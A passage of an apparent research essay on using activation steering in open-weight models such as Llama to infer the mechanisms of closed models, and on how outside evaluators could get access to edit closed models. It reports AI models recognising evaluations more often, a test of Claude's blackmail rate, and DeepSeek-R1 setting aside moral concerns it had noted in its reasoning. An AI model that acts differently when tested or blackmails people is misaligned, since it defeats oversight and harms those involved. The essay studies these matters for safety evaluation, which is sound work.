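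| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Jalal-Kamali then asked what makes Llama request clarification on some prompts and answer others. A probe on its activations just before the answer predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Steering at layer 40 with a difference-of-means direction raised the rate of clarification requests on 50 new prompts from 40% to 86%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%. Ablating the direction at every layer cut requests from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the two halves of the prompts exchanged.

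This is good evidence that the direction affects Llama's choice, though the controls could be stronger. The largest push was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so it may have disrupted the model more generally. The random control was for ablation, and in a model this wide, removing a random direction typically takes away only about 1% of an activation's length. The reversal under negative steering is more convincing, because general disruption is unlikely to make Llama answer every prompt directly.

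The design supports two separate conclusions, that the six models behave differently on these prompts and that Llama has a direction that influences whether it asks for clarification. It doesn't follow that Claude Opus 4.7, which asked even more often, has a similar direction. The direction also doesn't explain why Llama asks more often than Gemini, because it comes from contrasting prompts within Llama, not from comparing models. Studying Llama can't help explain why GPT-5 withholds its reasoning, because Llama never did so.

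One of the controls shows how easily a surrogate can mislead. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which had written none of the answers. The probe still predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, presumably because both models represent how ambiguous a prompt is. If a direction in Llama predicted when Claude asks for clarification, the reason might be the same.

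Researchers can strengthen the design by using the open model to make a prediction about the closed one. Suppose further edits showed that Llama's direction responds to missing details and not to an unkind tone. Adding the missing details should then make Opus ask fewer questions, while softening the tone should make little difference. A failed prediction would be evidence against a shared mechanism. The mechanisms could still differ if the prediction succeeded, because a model could detect an incomplete request in many ways.

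### Differences that could break the inference

Outsiders often don't know the size of a closed model, so they can't choose a surrogate to match it. In the Meta comparison, the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Belonging to the same family helped surprisingly little, with median agreement on BoolQ attributions of 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them.

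Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, may matter more. For example, OLMo could detect injected concepts only after preference training, whereas directions for sentiment carried over well between base and chat models. Inferences from open models to closed ones are therefore probably safer for properties that models learn from ordinary text than for properties that depend on how a company wants its assistant to behave. The table of six models shows how much the second kind can vary.

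Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers may hide it. The same answer can follow from different reasoning. When Jalal-Kamali told DeepSeek-R1 to leave out moral concerns, it complied in all 100 cases. In 83 of them it raised the relevant concern in its visible reasoning and then set it aside, and in the other 17 it never raised it. With a closed model, an outsider might see only the compliant answer. An edit that works on a model that answers at once may also have a different effect on one that writes thousands of tokens first and can correct itself along the way.

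The behaviour seen through a closed model's interface may not come from the model. If a content filter blocks a request, no direction in an open model corresponds to the refusal. The model behind the interface can also change. The Meta team got identical results from Gemini in five repeat runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier.

Finally, the closed model is often newer. Researchers who study an open model from 2024 may miss a behaviour that appeared only in 2026, such as a stronger tendency to recognise tests.

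### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

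Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in cyber-attack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber skills of six to seven months, from October 2026.

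The true gap between open and closed models may be wider than public scores suggest. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by a factor of almost two, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

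Even if correct, the four-month figure would be misleading for activation editing, because it describes the best open models, which few researchers edit. Gemma 2 9B, which several steering studies used, scores 119.5 on Epoch's index, below the 126.0 of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Few researchers edit the best open models partly because of hardware limits. On another index, according to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best one that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below it.

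A small lag also doesn't show that two models work alike, because a benchmark counts correct answers however the model reached them. GPT-5 and the open model Kimi K2.5 score nearly the same on Epoch's index (150.0 and 148.2), but Epoch's rough estimates of their training computation differ by a factor of 11. More direct support comes from the Meta study, in which pairs of models that agreed well on answers agreed only moderately on the evidence for them.

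The traits that safety researchers study can change substantially within a few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and it scored about 5 points higher on Epoch's index. AISI found that, when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. If two successive models from one company can differ that much, a similar index score is weak grounds for treating an open model as a stand-in for a closed one.

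### Testing the closed model itself

The alternative is to run the edit on the closed model, which someone with access to the weights has to do. There are several ways to arrange this:

| | Developer's own staff | Remote access for researchers | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experiment | The developer | The researcher, within set limits | The evaluator, within an agreed scope |
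| Who sees the activations | The developer | Depends on what the service returns | The evaluator, on company machines |
| Who can repeat it | The developer | Other approved researchers | Other admitted evaluators |
| Main weakness | Selective testing or reporting | Leaks and misuse through the service | Leaks, and dependence on the company |

Developers already do some of this work. OpenAI looked for persona features in GPT-4o, and Anthropic published introspection experiments on Claude and reported activation edits in its system cards. Developers can also easily reuse controls from work on open models. For example, Anthropic could compute directions from the bookshelf sentences that AISI used on GLM-5 and test whether they change Claude's rate of blackmail as much as its evaluation directions do. But Anthropic decides whether to run that test and whether to publish an embarrassing result.

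In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed a "research API" that would give trusted researchers remote access to closed models. They based the proposal on interviews and a review of published safety work, and found that interpretability researchers often need to both inspect and modify a model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in models they couldn't access.

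However, the core features they recommended did not include activation edits. They did include output logits, stable versions, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and more information about how the developer trained the model. They thought access to internals could become essential if interpretability methods matured, but the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how likely that was.

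The services OpenAI and Anthropic sell to ordinary customers do not currently offer even everything on that list. Claude and GPT-5 return no log-probabilities, Anthropic has retired most of the Claude models used in the published editing experiments, and OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning.

Companies have security reasons for caution. Solaiman and colleagues list the theft of model information among the risks of remote interfaces. Even output scores can reveal part of a model. Each full list of next-token scores is the final activation multiplied by the same output matrix, so someone with enough of these lists can work out the width of the residual stream and, apart from the choice of axes, the matrix itself. Activations from successive layers would reveal more, because someone could use them to train a copy of each layer. Researchers who can edit activations might also weaken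 a model's safeguards.

A company could let researchers test edits to a closed model without giving them its activations. A researcher could submit two sets of texts, a layer, an edit strength and some test questions. The company's software would compute the direction from the texts, run the edit and matched controls, and return only the scored answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs experiments on open models from similar descriptions. A company could also approve each user, limit requests and withdraw access after misuse, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights. The Decoder reports that AISI describes publishing weights as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

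These limits would make some research harder, because the researcher couldn't examine the activations when a result looked strange or check that the service ran the same model that customers use. Much of the work on open models, including the search for the features behind Gemma's introspective reports, depended on being able to examine the activations.

The commercial objections are harder to answer. A service that supports edits would take engineers and processors away from paying customers, and its results could reveal design choices or damage the model's reputation. Restricting what the service returns helps protect trade secrets but doesn't reduce the reputational risk, because outsiders want an independent test precisely so that it can reveal problems with the model.

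Evaluators working inside the company could examine activations without taking them off site. Bucknall and Trager cite a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. They add that little work had examined what access auditors would need. An auditor who can only send prompts could measure how often a model misbehaves, but couldn't edit its activations to test whether recognising the evaluation affected the result.

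Such an evaluator would still depend on the company for access to the right model, enough computing time and permission to publish. An agreement made before the tests could settle which controls to run and require that the results be published whatever they are. The company could keep the steering vectors private and still publish the effect sizes, the control results and the texts used to derive the vectors. Outsiders could then try the same experiment on an open model, though a different result there wouldn't show that the evaluator was wrong.
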